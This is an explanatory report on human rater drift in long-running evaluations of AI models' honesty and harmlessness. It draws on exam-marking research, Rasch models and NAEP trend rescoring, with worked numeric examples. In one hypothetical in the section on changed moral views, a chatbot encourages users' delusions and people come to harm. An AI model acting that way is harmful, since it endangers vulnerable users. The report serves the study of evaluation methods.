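# Human rater drift in long-running evaluations of AI model values

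## The problem of telling a changed model from a changed panel

Rater drift is a change over time in how people judge items that have not themselves changed. An examiner who would give the same stack of essays 14 out of 20 in June and 12 in July has drifted. Most research on it comes from education, medicine and psychology, where scores from different years have to be comparable. It also matters for AI, because developers and researchers ask people whether a model's answers are honest, harmless or morally acceptable, then compare these judgments from one model release to the next.

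Suppose a company recruits forty people to read conversations with its newest chatbot and score each transcript from 0 to 10 for honesty and for avoiding harm. The average is 7.0. Two years later, the company repeats the exercise on a new release, with the same instructions, and the average is again 7.0. The company can conclude that the new release behaves no better and no worse than the old one only if a 7 stands for the same conduct in both rounds.

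A rater is a person who scores, labels or compares items under a given instruction, and a panel is the group of raters whose pooled judgments serve as the reference in an evaluation. People fill this role because there is no answer key. Whether a reply to a worried patient was candid enough, for example, depends on what people, on reflection, count as candid. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) points out that developers train models on human judgments, buyers choose models from leaderboards built on human votes, and providers watch user ratings for signs that a release has got worse. In each case, someone treats a fall in the ratings as information about the model.

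### One observed change, two unknown ones

Severity is how low a rater or panel scores the same item compared with other raters, or with itself at another time. With that term the problem fits in one line:

mean score at time t = quality of the model judged at t − panel severity at t + noise

Write y for the mean score, q for quality, s for severity and e for noise. The change between two rounds is then

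y₂ − y₁ = (q₂ − q₁) − (s₂ − s₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

The company observes the left-hand side, which is zero. The right-hand side contains two unknown changes, one in the model and one in the panel, and the data cannot determine both. Adding the same number to q₂ and s₂ leaves the expected score unchanged. Statisticians call this a failure of identification. A bigger panel would not help. Ten thousand raters would remove almost all the noise and give a very precise estimate of quality minus severity, but the company still could not separate the two.

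To tell a changed model from a changed panel, the company needs something whose quality it knows is constant. It can use a frozen model, meaning one whose version does not change, such as a dated snapshot or a model with fixed open weights. It can't rely on a product name, because the model behind it may change. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that ChatGPT's underlying model handled a number of tasks differently in June 2023 than in March. Stored transcripts are simpler than a frozen model. An anchor item is an unchanged item that raters judge again in each round to measure change in the panel.

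Suppose the company kept the transcripts from the first round, which scored 7.0 at the time. The second panel scores them again, mixed in with the new ones, and gives them 6.4. The old transcripts haven't changed, so their q₂ − q₁ is zero and, apart from noise, the drop is due entirely to the change in panel, which means s₂ − s₁ = 0.6. For the new release, the equation becomes 0 = (q₂ − q₁) − 0.6. The new release is therefore 0.6 points better than the old one, although their raw averages were identical.

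The correction has its own error. If the change in score varies between transcripts with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a hundred stored transcripts are enough to estimate the average change to within about 0.3 points. With only twenty-five, the margin grows to about 0.6 points, which is as large as the effect in this example.

It also assumes that the shift is the same for all items. The raters might instead have grown stricter only about flattery. If half of the stored transcripts contain flattery and have lost 1.2 points each, while the other half have lost nothing, the average loss is again 0.6. But if only one in ten of the new release's transcripts contains flattery, the new release would have scored 7.12 by the earlier standard, an improvement of 0.12. By the present standard, it leads the old release by 0.6. Each figure is correct by its own standard, and the two match only when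 the same shift applies to both sets of transcripts.

Trend rescoring means having current raters score stored responses that were already scored in an earlier year. It is a routine check in educational testing, and *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) explains the worry behind it, which is that scorers have become stricter or more lenient between two uses of the same question. Skipping the check can lead to large errors. *Equating a Mixed-Format Test* (Liao et al., 2019) compared ways of putting scores from two forms of a test on one scale when the test mixes multiple-choice questions with written answers. Linking the forms through written answers that kept their old scores produced a large error. Linking through multiple-choice questions alone reduced the bias in the range where most candidates scored, but still left an error of more than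 half a raw score point. A values evaluation has no multiple-choice questions to use for linking.

### What changes, and in whom

In the equation, severity is the only property of a panel that can change. In practice, raters also change in accuracy, meaning how close they come to the right verdict where there is one, and in how they use the scale. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, found that during the scoring of a 2002 American school-leavers' examination in English literature, some raters changed in accuracy and others in their use of the score categories.

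A change in how raters use the scale can leave the average score unchanged. Jin and Eckes (2022) describe centrality, in which raters' scores cluster around the middle of the scale more than the performances warrant. Suppose a panel once gave three stored transcripts 2, 5 and 8, and now gives them 3.5, 5 and 6.5. The mean is 5 both times, but the gap between the lowest and highest scores has halved. A company that looked only at the mean would conclude that its panel had not changed.

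A shift in what the criterion means is harder to identify. The closest research is on how patients report their own health. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) defines a "response shift" as any case where the change in scores is not fully explained by change in what they are meant to measure. The paper describes several ways this can happen. A man who rates his back pain at 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain at 3 after having a kidney stone, because his idea of a 10 has changed (recalibration). Someone left with a lasting disability by a crash may give friendships more weight in their quality of life, and physical ability less (reprioritization). A person who has been through depression may start to count exhaustion as part of mental health, having previously thought of it as physical (reconceptualization). In organisational research, Golembiewski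 made a similar distinction in 1976 between "beta" change, in which people recalibrate the scale, and "gamma" change, in which they redefine the domain.

The patients were scoring themselves, while raters of AI transcripts score someone else's words, so the mechanisms may not occur in the same proportions. The distinctions between them still apply. A rater who has used many excellent chatbots may expect a better response before giving a 7. Another may give more weight to candour and less to politeness within the same honesty score. A third may once have taken "honest" to mean free of false statements, and now think it also rules out true statements that leave a false impression. Only the first change looks much like subtracting a constant from every score.

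A rater's scores can also fall because the rater has become more accurate. Chen and colleagues separate a rater's threshold, the quality an answer must reach before the rater accepts it, from the rater's scrutiny. A rater who has learned to spot invented citations will correctly mark down a transcript that they would once have passed. This rater has become both more severe and more accurate, but the drop in scores alone can't distinguish them from a rater who has only raised their threshold.

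There remains the matter of who has moved. The drop from 7.0 to 6.4 on the stored transcripts could come about in very different ways in a panel of ten:

- One rater has become harsher by 6 points and nine have not changed. This is individual drift, and a look at each rater's scores exposes it.
- All ten have become harsher by 0.6. This is collective drift: the whole panel has shifted, and its members still agree with one another.
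- Nobody has changed, but four members have left and their replacements score 1.5 points lower. This is panel turnover, a change in who sits on the panel.

Following the same people over time helps distinguish turnover in the panel from adaptation to better AI. If only turnover is at work, Chen and colleagues note, individual raters' verdicts should not change. If people adapt to better AI, long-standing raters should grow harsher, and newcomers should be harsh from the start because they formed their expectations elsewhere. So a company that replaces its whole panel every year has not escaped collective drift, since it may be recruiting people who have already drifted.

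### Why high agreement proves little about drift

Evaluators usually judge a panel's quality by inter-rater agreement, which is how closely different raters agree on the same items at about the same time. The invented scores below are from three raters who read the same three stored transcripts twice, two years apart.

| Transcript | Rater 1, then → now | Rater 2, then → now | Rater 3, then → now |
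|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 → 8 | 8 → 7 | 9 → 8 |
| B | 7 → 6 | 7 → 6 | 6 → 5 |
| C | 6 → 5 | 6 → 5 | 5 → 4 |
| Mean | 7.3 → 6.3 | 7.0 → 6.0 | 6.7 → 5.7 |

The panel's overall mean has fallen from 7.0 to 6.0. In both years, no two raters differ by more than one point on any transcript, and exactly a third of the possible pairs of scores match. The correlations between raters are also unchanged. Agreement statistics depend on how raters differ from each other within a round, so subtracting one point from every score doesn't affect them. A panel can therefore report excellent agreement every year while its standard moves steadily in one direction.

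Having the same raters score the transcripts again would reveal the shift, provided the evaluator uses a suitable statistic for test-retest reliability, which is how closely a rater's second judgment of an item matches the first. In the table, no rater repeats a score, so the rate of exact repetition is zero. Yet the correlation between each rater's first and second scores is perfect, because the order of the transcripts and the gaps between their scores are unchanged. An evaluator who reported only that correlation, or only agreement between raters, would miss the drift.

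In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) compare how much people who label text for language research agree with one another and with their own earlier labels. Where labellers agree with one another but not with their earlier labels, they suspect "systematic errors" or "value changes". They do not expect to see this combination often, except when values shift across a whole population over a longer period, and they name the #MeToo and Black Lives Matter movements as events that might cause such a shift. This kind of shift is the main concern for a values evaluation that spans several years.

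In a two-week experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, sixteen people labelled fifty texts in each of four tasks, then labelled them again. They repeated their earlier label 74% of the time, while two different people agreed 67% of the time. The researchers had picked texts on which earlier labellers disagreed, so the rate for ordinary material may well be higher. Inconsistency of this kind is not necessarily drift, because if a quarter of the labels flip but as many flip one way as the other, the panel's average barely moves. The figures show that a single rater's change of mind is weak evidence of anything, and that an evaluator has to look for a common direction across many items. Few researchers in the field could have done this, since Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers that reported how consistent labellers were with themselves, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive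 of computational linguistics.

### Instrumentation and observer drift

Social scientists noticed this problem long before chatbots existed. In the early 1960s, *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, by the American psychologists Campbell and Stanley, listed ways that comparing measurements before and after a treatment can mislead. One was "instrumentation", in which a change in the instrument's calibration, or in the observers or scorers, changes the measurements. Campbell had earlier called it "instrument decay", by analogy with a spring scale that stretches with use. But the causes listed for human observers include learning as well as fatigue, since a classroom observer may be more skilled on the second visit, or more blasé. Campbell and Stanley also counted the replacement of one observer by another, which this report calls turnover.

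Their suggested remedy for essays was to shuffle the early and late ones together and have someone grade them all without knowing which came first. The grader then applies that day's standard to both sets, and the old grades are not needed. The company in the example did the same when it mixed its stored transcripts with the new ones.

By the early 1970s, psychologists who recorded behaviour in homes and classrooms were writing about "observer drift". Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, trained eighteen students to code videotaped interactions between mothers and children until each student matched a set of criterion codings at least 70% of the time on two successive days. When the experimenters then announced that training was over and real data collection had begun, agreement with the criterion dropped by 16% on average.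 It dropped whether the students believed that nobody would check their work, that someone would check a random fifth of it, or that checks would come only in announced sessions. Students in the last group did better in the announced sessions than in the sessions around them, so a researcher who relied on the announced sessions would have overestimated the quality of the data from the others.

The result is about accuracy more than severity, and accuracy dropped suddenly, then stayed fairly level. That looks more like the effect of leaving supervision than a gradually rising standard. Taplin and Reid suspected that the students had not mastered the code, since agreement was lower where the scenes were more complicated. Still, they could measure the drop only because two experimenters had replayed the tape until they agreed on a coding of every segment. Two careful people can settle whether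 a mother spoke or smiled in this way, but a panel that judges honesty has no such record and can check itself only against its own earlier verdicts.

In the same literature, O'Leary and Kent described shared drift in 1973. Observers who train and work together can come to agree more with each other and less with observers from outside the group. Measured agreement within such a group would improve despite the drift.

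### Changed rules and changed minds

A company may also rewrite its instructions between rounds, for instance by telling raters to count flattery as a breach of honesty. Scores will probably fall, but this is not drift, which happens while the written instructions stay the same. The company chose the change and knows its date, and it can measure the effect by having raters score one batch of transcripts under both versions.

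A considered change of moral view is harder to deal with. Suppose the raters read about people who came to harm after a chatbot encouraged their delusions, think it over, and start to mark down sympathetic replies that they once approved. In the equation this is a rise in s, and under the bare definition it counts as drift. No calculation on the scores can distinguish it from boredom or habit. The company would have to ask the raters for their reasons and check whether they stand by the new verdict when shown the old one.

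The right correction depends on why the raters changed. An evaluator who finds the effects of boredom in a trend line should remove them. But if the raters have learned something, it seems wrong to hold them to the view they have given up. It may be better to judge the old release again by the new standard and publish the original scores alongside the new ones.

### Scores and choices

Raters in the company's evaluation make absolute judgments, which means they judge each item by itself, for example by giving it a score or labeling it "acceptable". In a comparative judgment, a rater sees two items together and chooses between them. If a rater of severity s values reply A at q_A − s and reply B at q_B − s, the difference is q_A − q_B, which does not depend on s.

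Chen and colleagues model a person who sees two answers, rejects both if the better one falls below a threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. A higher threshold leads to more rejections but does not change which answer the person prefers. They caution that it can still change the winning answer's share of the remaining choices, if the pairs that people newly reject differ from the rest. In their data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers from two anonymous models, rejections of unchanged models grew more common between 2023 and 2024, while the stronger model's share of the clear choices showed no trend in 2024.

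If raters prefer the new release's reply to the old one's in 60% of pairs, the company knows which release they like better but not whether either is fit to publish. Comparison also cancels out a shift in the raters' standards only if the shift affects both replies equally. Raters who have come to regard tact as mildly dishonest may now choose a blunt reply over a gentle one, where two years ago they chose the gentle one, even though neither reply has changed.

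## Exam markers followed over days and over a decade

Examination boards keep records of who marked which script and when, and some employ the same markers for years. Researchers can use these records to follow a marker's severity from day to day or over a decade, and to see how marking changes when people join or leave a panel. Exam markers also tend to work under closer control than people who judge a chatbot's honesty. They train on a detailed rubric, and team leaders check their scores. Drift that persists under those conditions probably won't disappear in a looser setting.

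### Separating a strict marker from weak scripts

A marker with a low average may be strict, or may simply have received weak scripts. To tell the two apart, researchers often use the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. It describes each step on the marking scale by the odds that a marker awards the higher of two neighbouring scores and not the lower one:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − β − γ − dₖ

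Pₖ is the probability of score k, θ is the candidate's ability, β is the difficulty of the task and γ is the marker's severity. The threshold dₖ is the difficulty of getting from a score of k − 1 to k.

Suppose a candidate has ability 1, a task has difficulty 0, and the threshold between two scores is 0.5. When choosing between those scores, a marker of severity 0 has log-odds of 0.5 of giving the higher one, which is a probability of 62%. The probability falls to 50% for a marker of severity 0.5 and to 38% for a marker of severity 1. In a values evaluation, the AI model would be the candidate and the prompt would be the task.

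The formula still has the identification problem, because raising every ability and every severity by the same amount changes no probability. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, uses the standard solution of setting one marker's severity to zero. The other severities are then measured relative to that marker, who may be strict or lenient by an outside standard.

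To estimate those distances, the board needs scripts that connect the markers. If A and B both mark one script, and B and C both mark another, the board can compare A with C through B. If one team marks only northern schools, another marks only southern ones, and the northern marks are higher, the board can't tell whether the northern pupils are better or the southern team is stricter. Having everyone mark everything is expensive, so boards often give each script to two markers and vary the pairs.

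In the Advanced Placement English literature examination in the United States, only one marker scores each essay, so ordinary essays can't be used to compare markers directly. For *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP English Literature and Composition Examination* (2007), Wolfe, Myford and colleagues therefore had a panel of very experienced markers choose a set of benchmark essays and agree on a score for each. Markers received copies of these essays during the live scoring. The researchers also recorded when each marker started and finished each packet of essays, so they could look for changes over time.

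### Letting severity vary

The basic model gives each marker a single severity for the whole period. The simplest extension subtracts one more term for each day or session, which captures the average change across markers. But if one marker becomes harsher and another becomes more lenient by the same amount, this term stays at zero. Other researchers have therefore estimated a separate severity for each marker in each period. This shows individual drift, but each estimate rests on fewer scores, and the method treats a marker's severity on Tuesday as unrelated to their severity on Monday.

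Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, connects the periods:

γₜ ~ Normal(γₜ₋₁, σ)

A marker's severity in period t is most likely to be close to their severity in the period before, and σ is the typical size of the change. Each marker has their own σ, which is near zero for a steady marker and large for an erratic one, so it also summarizes how much that marker drifts.

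Linking the periods helps most when scores are scarce. Uto simulated markers with known severities and compared the estimates made with and without the link. On a scale where markers' starting severities have a standard deviation of 1, the link reduced the typical error by 0.079 when every marker scored every script, and by 0.124 when only two markers scored each script.

Uto also tested the model on real raters. Ten raters scored 134 student essays over four days, a quarter of them each day, in a different random order for each rater. Five more raters scored the essays while following instructions to distort their scoring: one had to become stricter every day, one had to become more lenient, one had to alternate between the two, and two had to misuse the score categories. The model's estimates matched these instructions. Among the ten ordinary raters, one grew more lenient over the first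 three days, two grew stricter over the first two, and a fourth changed every day. The other six changed little or not at all.

With scarce data, however, the analyst's prior assumptions affect the result. When Uto assumed that hardly any raters drift, the model missed some of the real changes in the simulated data. With a looser assumption, steady raters appeared to drift. An evaluator who has only a few scores per rater in each round may partly find the amount of drift they expected.

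*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) models two other changes in scoring besides shifts in severity. A score may depend on the person the rater judged just before, since raters may unintentionally compare the two. A rater's discrimination, meaning how sharply their scores separate good work from bad, may also rise or fall during a session as the rater learns or tires. Estimating either effect requires a record of the order in which each rater saw the items, which an evaluator of AI models would have to save from the start.

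Loss of discrimination may do more damage than a change in severity. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) reports simulations in which changes in severity had little effect on how accurately a statistical model sorted essays into score classes, while changes in discrimination had a larger effect. The model estimates each rater's cutoffs between scores, so it can adjust for cutoffs that have moved, but it can't restore distinctions the rater no longer makes. A plain average of scores, which most evaluations report, doesn't adjust for either change.

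### Linking days and linking years

Uto's experiment shuffled the order of the essays, so one rater might read an essay on the first day and another might read it on the fourth. If every rater had become harsher by the fourth day, scores from that day would have been lower than the scores other raters had given the same essays earlier. Shuffling therefore makes drift detectable within a season even when all the raters drift together.

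This link breaks between years, because new candidates write new scripts. Uto (2020) explains that putting two examinations on one scale requires some overlap in at least two of candidates, tasks and markers. Boards seldom ask candidates to sit both examinations, because that would burden the candidates and let them benefit from practice. Boards usually reuse some tasks and markers, hold these at their estimated values from the first year, and estimate everything else relative to them. Linacre recommended at least five shared markers and five shared tasks but, as Uto notes, gave no basis for the figure.

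Fixing a marker's severity at last year's value means assuming that the marker has not drifted. O'Neill (1999), in *Adjusting for Rater Severity Over Time*, describes a check in which the testing body compares the returning markers with one another and treats any marker whose severity has changed relative to the rest as a new marker. The check can fail when few markers return. If two of four have become more lenient relative to the other two, by about the same amount, the testing body cannot tell from the scores whether the first pair became more lenient or the second pair became stricter. O'Neill suggests trusting the pair with the steadier history.

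O'Neill also considers it reasonable to conclude that severity has not changed when all the returning markers keep their relative positions. That is sound if markers drift independently. But if all four have become stricter by the same amount, the check misses the change, and the board will conclude that this year's candidates are weaker. Reusing an essay question doesn't help, because different people are answering it. The board would need to re-mark some of last year's answers, as some school surveys do.

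Similarly, a company that keeps twenty of its forty raters from one release to the next can measure how strict the newcomers are relative to those twenty, but it cannot tell from the returning raters' scores for the new release whether they have all become stricter or more lenient together.

### Drift within a marking season

A judge's severity can change within days. Congdon and McQueen (2000), whose study Park reviews, followed 16 judges who rated the work of 8,285 primary-school pupils over seven days. They fitted the many-facet model to each day's ratings separately and found significant differences in severity between judges, and between different days for the same judge.

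Exam boards often respond to such results by giving raters feedback. *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) tested this during the scoring of an essay in the Golden State Examination, a Californian school examination. Hoskens and Wilson estimated each rater's severity in five successive periods and passed the estimates to the "table leaders" who supervised the raters. The leaders interpreted the estimates and reported back to the raters, whose severities drifted towards the mean.

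It is hard to say why the raters converged. Hoskens and Wilson planned to compare raters who received feedback with a control condition, but the comparison failed, they believed, because the table leaders had contaminated it. The raters may have responded to the feedback or simply become more alike by working together. Some of the movement could also be chance, since a rater who looks extreme in one period will often look less so in the next. Whatever the cause, the raters were approaching their own average, which could also have been moving.

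When experts have already scored some of the scripts, a researcher can see whether markers are moving towards the intended standard or away from it. *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009), a report from the University of Bristol, studied markers of the writing test that pupils in England took in summer 2008. The markers took a series of checks on scripts that an expert panel had marked. Their average severity did not change significantly except on the shorter writing task. On that task, experienced markers began 0.4 of a mark below the experts and new markers 0.9 below. By the fifth check, the experienced markers had become more lenient by a quarter of a mark and the new ones by half a mark. This change counts as drift, but it brought both groups closer to the experts. The markers knew they could lose their jobs if they did badly on the checks, so they may have marked ordinary scripts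 differently.

In *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011), novices, experienced markers and team leaders were about equally accurate when they scored an English essay, and their accuracy changed in similar ways over time. Individual markers, however, varied significantly from one time to another. The changes in accuracy that Myford and Wolfe found also affected only some raters. A researcher who looked only at the average marker would have missed these individual changes.

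The same contrast appears in a much larger set of scores, from English tests that pupils in 11 American states and territories took in 2017. The scoring company hid answers that experts had already scored among the raters' normal work, at a rate of about one in twenty. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) analyses 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to these answers. On a scale from 0 to 2, the raters differed from the experts by 0.15 points on average. As a group they became neither more nor less accurate over time, but individuals varied significantly from day to day.

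This is good evidence that accuracy stayed stable, but weaker evidence that severity did, because the measure ignores the direction of an error. A panel that scored one answer in seven a point too high at first, and one in seven a point too low later, would look equally accurate throughout.

### The same markers over several years

*A Longitudinal Study of Judge Leniency* (Lunz, 1999) followed 57 judges through 17 rounds of a practical examination in histology, the preparation and study of tissue samples, between 1987 and 1996. The judges assessed 4,683 candidates, and the typical judge took part in six rounds. Lunz analysed all the rounds together to create a common scale, then fixed the values of the candidates, projects and tasks on this scale and let each judge's leniency vary from round to round.

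Some judges were very consistent. On a scale from 0 for the most lenient judge to 100 for the most severe, one judge stayed within a 10-point range despite missing four rounds in a row. Two others both averaged 43, but one hardly moved after the first several rounds while the other kept shifting. Another two went from relatively severe to relatively lenient over the years. In this kind of analysis, a shift shared by all judges could look like a change in the candidates. Lunz found no significant difference in average candidate ability between rounds, which counts against a large shared drift unless a real change in the candidates' ability offset it.

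Other researchers have found less stability in individual raters. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers a large group of raters who marked the writing paper of a national examination in English as a foreign language from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency were unstable and difficult, though not impossible, to predict from one year to the next. Past data became less useful as the group's membership changed. The group as a whole became more stable when it kept its members. Years with few returning raters and many newcomers, termed "cultural shocks" in the article, made it less stable and harder to predict.

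This is an argument for keeping the same people on the panel of a values evaluation. But raters who stay together may become more predictable because they have settled on a shared standard, which may not be the one they started with.

Data from a Finnish speaking test suggest that a group of raters can drift together. Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou (2024), in *Communal factors in rater severity and consistency over time*, studied 45 rating sessions between 2009 and 2019, in which 104 raters assessed 59,899 people. The raters as a group became somewhat more lenient. The lead examiner, the switch between on-site and remote work, and the community of raters and its habits could all influence how people rated. Many raters share these conditions, so they can shift a whole panel's ratings in one direction. However, the conclusion that the raters became more lenient depends on how the sessions are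 linked, since better speakers would also have raised the scores.

In a second article on the same data, *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal*, Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou report that raters became slightly more lenient as they gained experience, by an amount that depended on the type of experience. Raters who skipped sessions were more likely to be inconsistent, which the researchers link to losing touch with the rater community. The steady judge in Lunz's study shows that a long absence does not always have this effect. Raters who skip sessions may also differ from the rest in other ways, so the Finnish result does not establish that the breaks caused the inconsistency.

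A correction for rater severity goes out of date if the raters' severity changes. Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009) tested such corrections in *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, using scores from the clinical skills part of the American medical licensing examination. According to Park's review, adjusting scores with earlier estimates of each rater's severity worked within one to two months, but after five to six months it was ineffective and could make the scores worse. A company that measured its raters' severity for one release should therefore measure it again before correcting scores for the next.

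### When individual drift cancels out

Even when raters drift, the effect on a large testing programme can be tiny. Palermo, Bunch and Ridge (2019), in *Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, compared raters' scores with experts' scores in three consecutive rounds, from 2016 to 2018, of a test used by several American states. Raters' severity was fairly stable in mathematics. In English, they became slightly stricter on short answers, while on essays they became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. According to *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019), a summary from Measurement Incorporated, which employed the three researchers, the cumulative effect on pupils' results was less than one scaled score point. The scales were 432 to 582 points wide, so the shift was under a quarter of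 one per cent of the range.

Averages can be so steady partly because independent changes offset one another. If each rater's severity changes independently between two rounds by a random amount, up or down, with a standard deviation of 1 point on a 10-point scale, that is a lot of drift for one rater. But the average of forty such changes has a standard deviation of only 1/√40, or 0.16 points, and with a thousand raters it falls to 0.03. A candidate whose script goes to a marker who has become harsher still gets a lower score, even if the panel's average is unchanged.

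The cancellation depends on independence. If the changes of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, and each change has a standard deviation of τ, the standard deviation of the change in the panel's average is

τ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

for a panel of n raters. With τ = 1 and a correlation of just 0.1, the figure for forty raters rises from 0.16 to 0.35. For a thousand raters it is 0.32, ten times as large as without the correlation. Recruiting more people hardly helps after that, because the part of the change that everyone shares never averages out. A new lead examiner or a switch to remote work could produce such a correlation in exam marking. For people who judge chatbots, widely shared experience of better ones could do the same.

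Large programmes also spread their scores over many questions, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. This was less likely in the statewide test that Yen, Ochieng and colleagues analysed in *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, because its writing section combined 32 to 40 multiple-choice questions with a single essay, which two raters scored from 0 to 5. The researchers had the first year's answers scored again to adjust for the change in rater severity between two years, and this adjustment changed how pupils were classified into proficiency levels. The change in severity had no consistent direction across grades and subjects, so a statewide average could have hidden much of the problem.

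A values evaluation in which one panel gives each transcript a single honesty score is more like the essay in this example than the multi-state programme, because it has few separate scores across which errors could cancel out.

### When the panel changes its members

Turnover can make a panel stricter even if no individual rater's standards change. Suppose the company from the first section has forty raters who give its stored transcripts an average of 7.0. Twenty leave, and the twenty who stay still average 7.0. The replacements give the same transcripts an average of 6.5, so the panel's average falls by 0.25 points to 6.75.

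If w is the share of the panel that stays, and its size remains the same, any change in the average score for unchanged transcripts splits into two parts:

change = w × (stayers now − stayers then) + (1 − w) × (newcomers now − leavers then)

In the example, the first part is 0.5 × 0 and the second is 0.5 × (−0.5), which add up to −0.25. The company can calculate both parts if it has kept each rater's scores and not just the panel average. The formula isolates changes in the panel only if everyone scores the same stored transcripts or comparable random samples of them. If the newcomers score only the latest release, the second part also includes any change in the model.

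Replacing raters shifts the panel's average a little even when the new raters come from the same population. If individual severities have a standard deviation of 1 point, randomly replacing twenty of forty raters changes the average by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Replacing five of ten raters raises that standard deviation to 0.32. A larger panel reduces this random error, but it does not reduce the shift caused by a systematic difference between old and new raters, such as when a company first recruits crowd workers and later ethicists.

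Turnover can also hide drift. In a hypothetical panel, raters give 0.1 points more with each year of experience, in line with the Finnish finding that raters become more lenient over time. The panel has five equal groups, with zero to four years of experience, and every year the most experienced group leaves and a new group joins. The four-fifths who stay raise the panel's average by 0.08. The newcomers, a fifth of the panel, give scores 0.4 points lower than the leavers did, which lowers the average by 0.08. The average therefore stays the same even though every remaining rater is drifting. It would start to rise by 0.1 a year if the company stopped replacing people, and would drop by 0.2 if the company replaced everyone with newcomers at once.

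The same split is harder to interpret when drift and turnover coincide. Suppose newcomers have replaced half the panel. The remaining raters now score the stored transcripts 0.3 points lower than they used to, and the newcomers score them 0.2 points lower than the departed raters did. The formula attributes −0.15 to the remaining raters and −0.10 to the change of members, for a total of −0.25. The company seems to have recruited stricter people.

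But the leavers' scores date from the earlier round. If their scoring would have shifted as the stayers' did, they would now also score 0.3 points lower, and the newcomers would be 0.1 points more lenient than the people they replaced. On this reading, drift accounts for −0.30 and the change of members for +0.05. The total is again −0.25, but turnover has made the panel more lenient instead of stricter. The scores fit both readings because nobody knows how the leavers would judge the transcripts today. To find out, the company would have to ask some of them to score the transcripts again.

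## School surveys that rescore stored answers from earlier years

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government survey of what school pupils know and can do, uses trend rescoring to cope with rater drift and turnover. Current raters rescore pupils' answers from earlier years, and NAEP requires their scores to be much the same as the original ones. This doesn't require finding raters who have left. NAEP also doesn't need to know which current raters are new and which have changed their standards, as long as the group as a whole scores the way the earlier group did.

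The number of people NAEP employs to score reading varies widely. It was 235 in 2015, 152 in 2017, 327 in 2019 and 231 in 2022. The 2022 group scored about 1.5 million answers.

### From stored answers to retraining

When a question is new, staff write a scoring guide, choose sample answers for each score and put together a training packet. After the question's first full use, NAEP rarely changes the guide, and trainers use the same packet for as long as the question stays in the survey. They also keep notes on how they scored awkward answers, so that a trainer several years later can score similar ones the same way.

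New raters train on one question at a time. They go through the guide, discuss the sample answers and score practice sets. For the harder questions, they must also match the experts' scores on at least 70% of a qualifying set. If the question comes from an earlier survey, they also practice on stored answers. NAEP's *Calibration of Scoring Raters* (2007) says these answers are already in the scoring system with their scores from the earlier year. Teams generally do a fresh practice set at the start of a shift and after any break longer than fifteen minutes.

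Then the raters score old answers as a test. The system shows them one answer at a time, with nothing else the pupil wrote. The old score has to stay hidden for the test to be valid. Raters must pass before they score the current year's answers. They get more old answers throughout the scoring period, because a single test at the start would miss the kind of drift that exam markers show within days.

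A supervisor compares the new scores with the old, and if they differ too much, the team stops scoring. The supervisor and the trainer work out what went wrong, and usually discuss more answers with the raters or retrain them before scoring resumes. If nothing brings the scores back into line, analysts can, according to Donoghue and Sgammato, drop the question or treat it as a different question in each year, so that it no longer links the two years.

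### A small drift that passes or fails

The supervisor's main tool is a t test, which compares the average change in scores with the change that chance alone might produce. NAEP's *t statistics* gives the formula:

t = D / (s / √N)

The t statistic is D divided by its standard error, s / √N. D is the mean of the new scores minus the mean of the old ones, s is the standard deviation of the individual differences, and N is the number of answers. NAEP accepts any t between −1.5 and 1.5.

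Suppose the new raters score 0.04 points lower on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4. With 100 answers, the standard error is 0.04 and t is −1, so the raters continue. With 400 answers, the standard error is 0.02 and t is −2, so they stop. The same drift passes the test with up to 225 answers and fails with more.

NAEP chose one strict limit for all questions, whatever the number of answers. It estimates that, with large samples, about 15% of teams that haven't drifted will fail. A team that took ten independent tests would have about an 80% chance of at least one false alarm. The strict limit makes sense for a survey whose scorers can stop to discuss a failed test, because a false alarm takes an hour or so of discussion, while a missed drift affects the national trend.

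However, passing a drift check on a small sample is weak evidence that raters have stayed consistent. With 100 answers and an observed change of −0.04, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.04, so the true shift toward harsher scoring may be three times the observed one. An evaluator of AI models would do better to decide first how much drift is tolerable, then rescore enough stored transcripts to rule out anything larger.

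The choice of old answers can also make raters appear to have drifted when they have not changed. Suppose a second rater agrees with 90% of the first rater's right marks and 90% of the wrong marks. If the stored sample has equal numbers of each, the share marked right stays at 50%. But if 80% of the sample was originally marked right, the second reading gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. The raters appear to have become stricter because their inconsistency changes more marks from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

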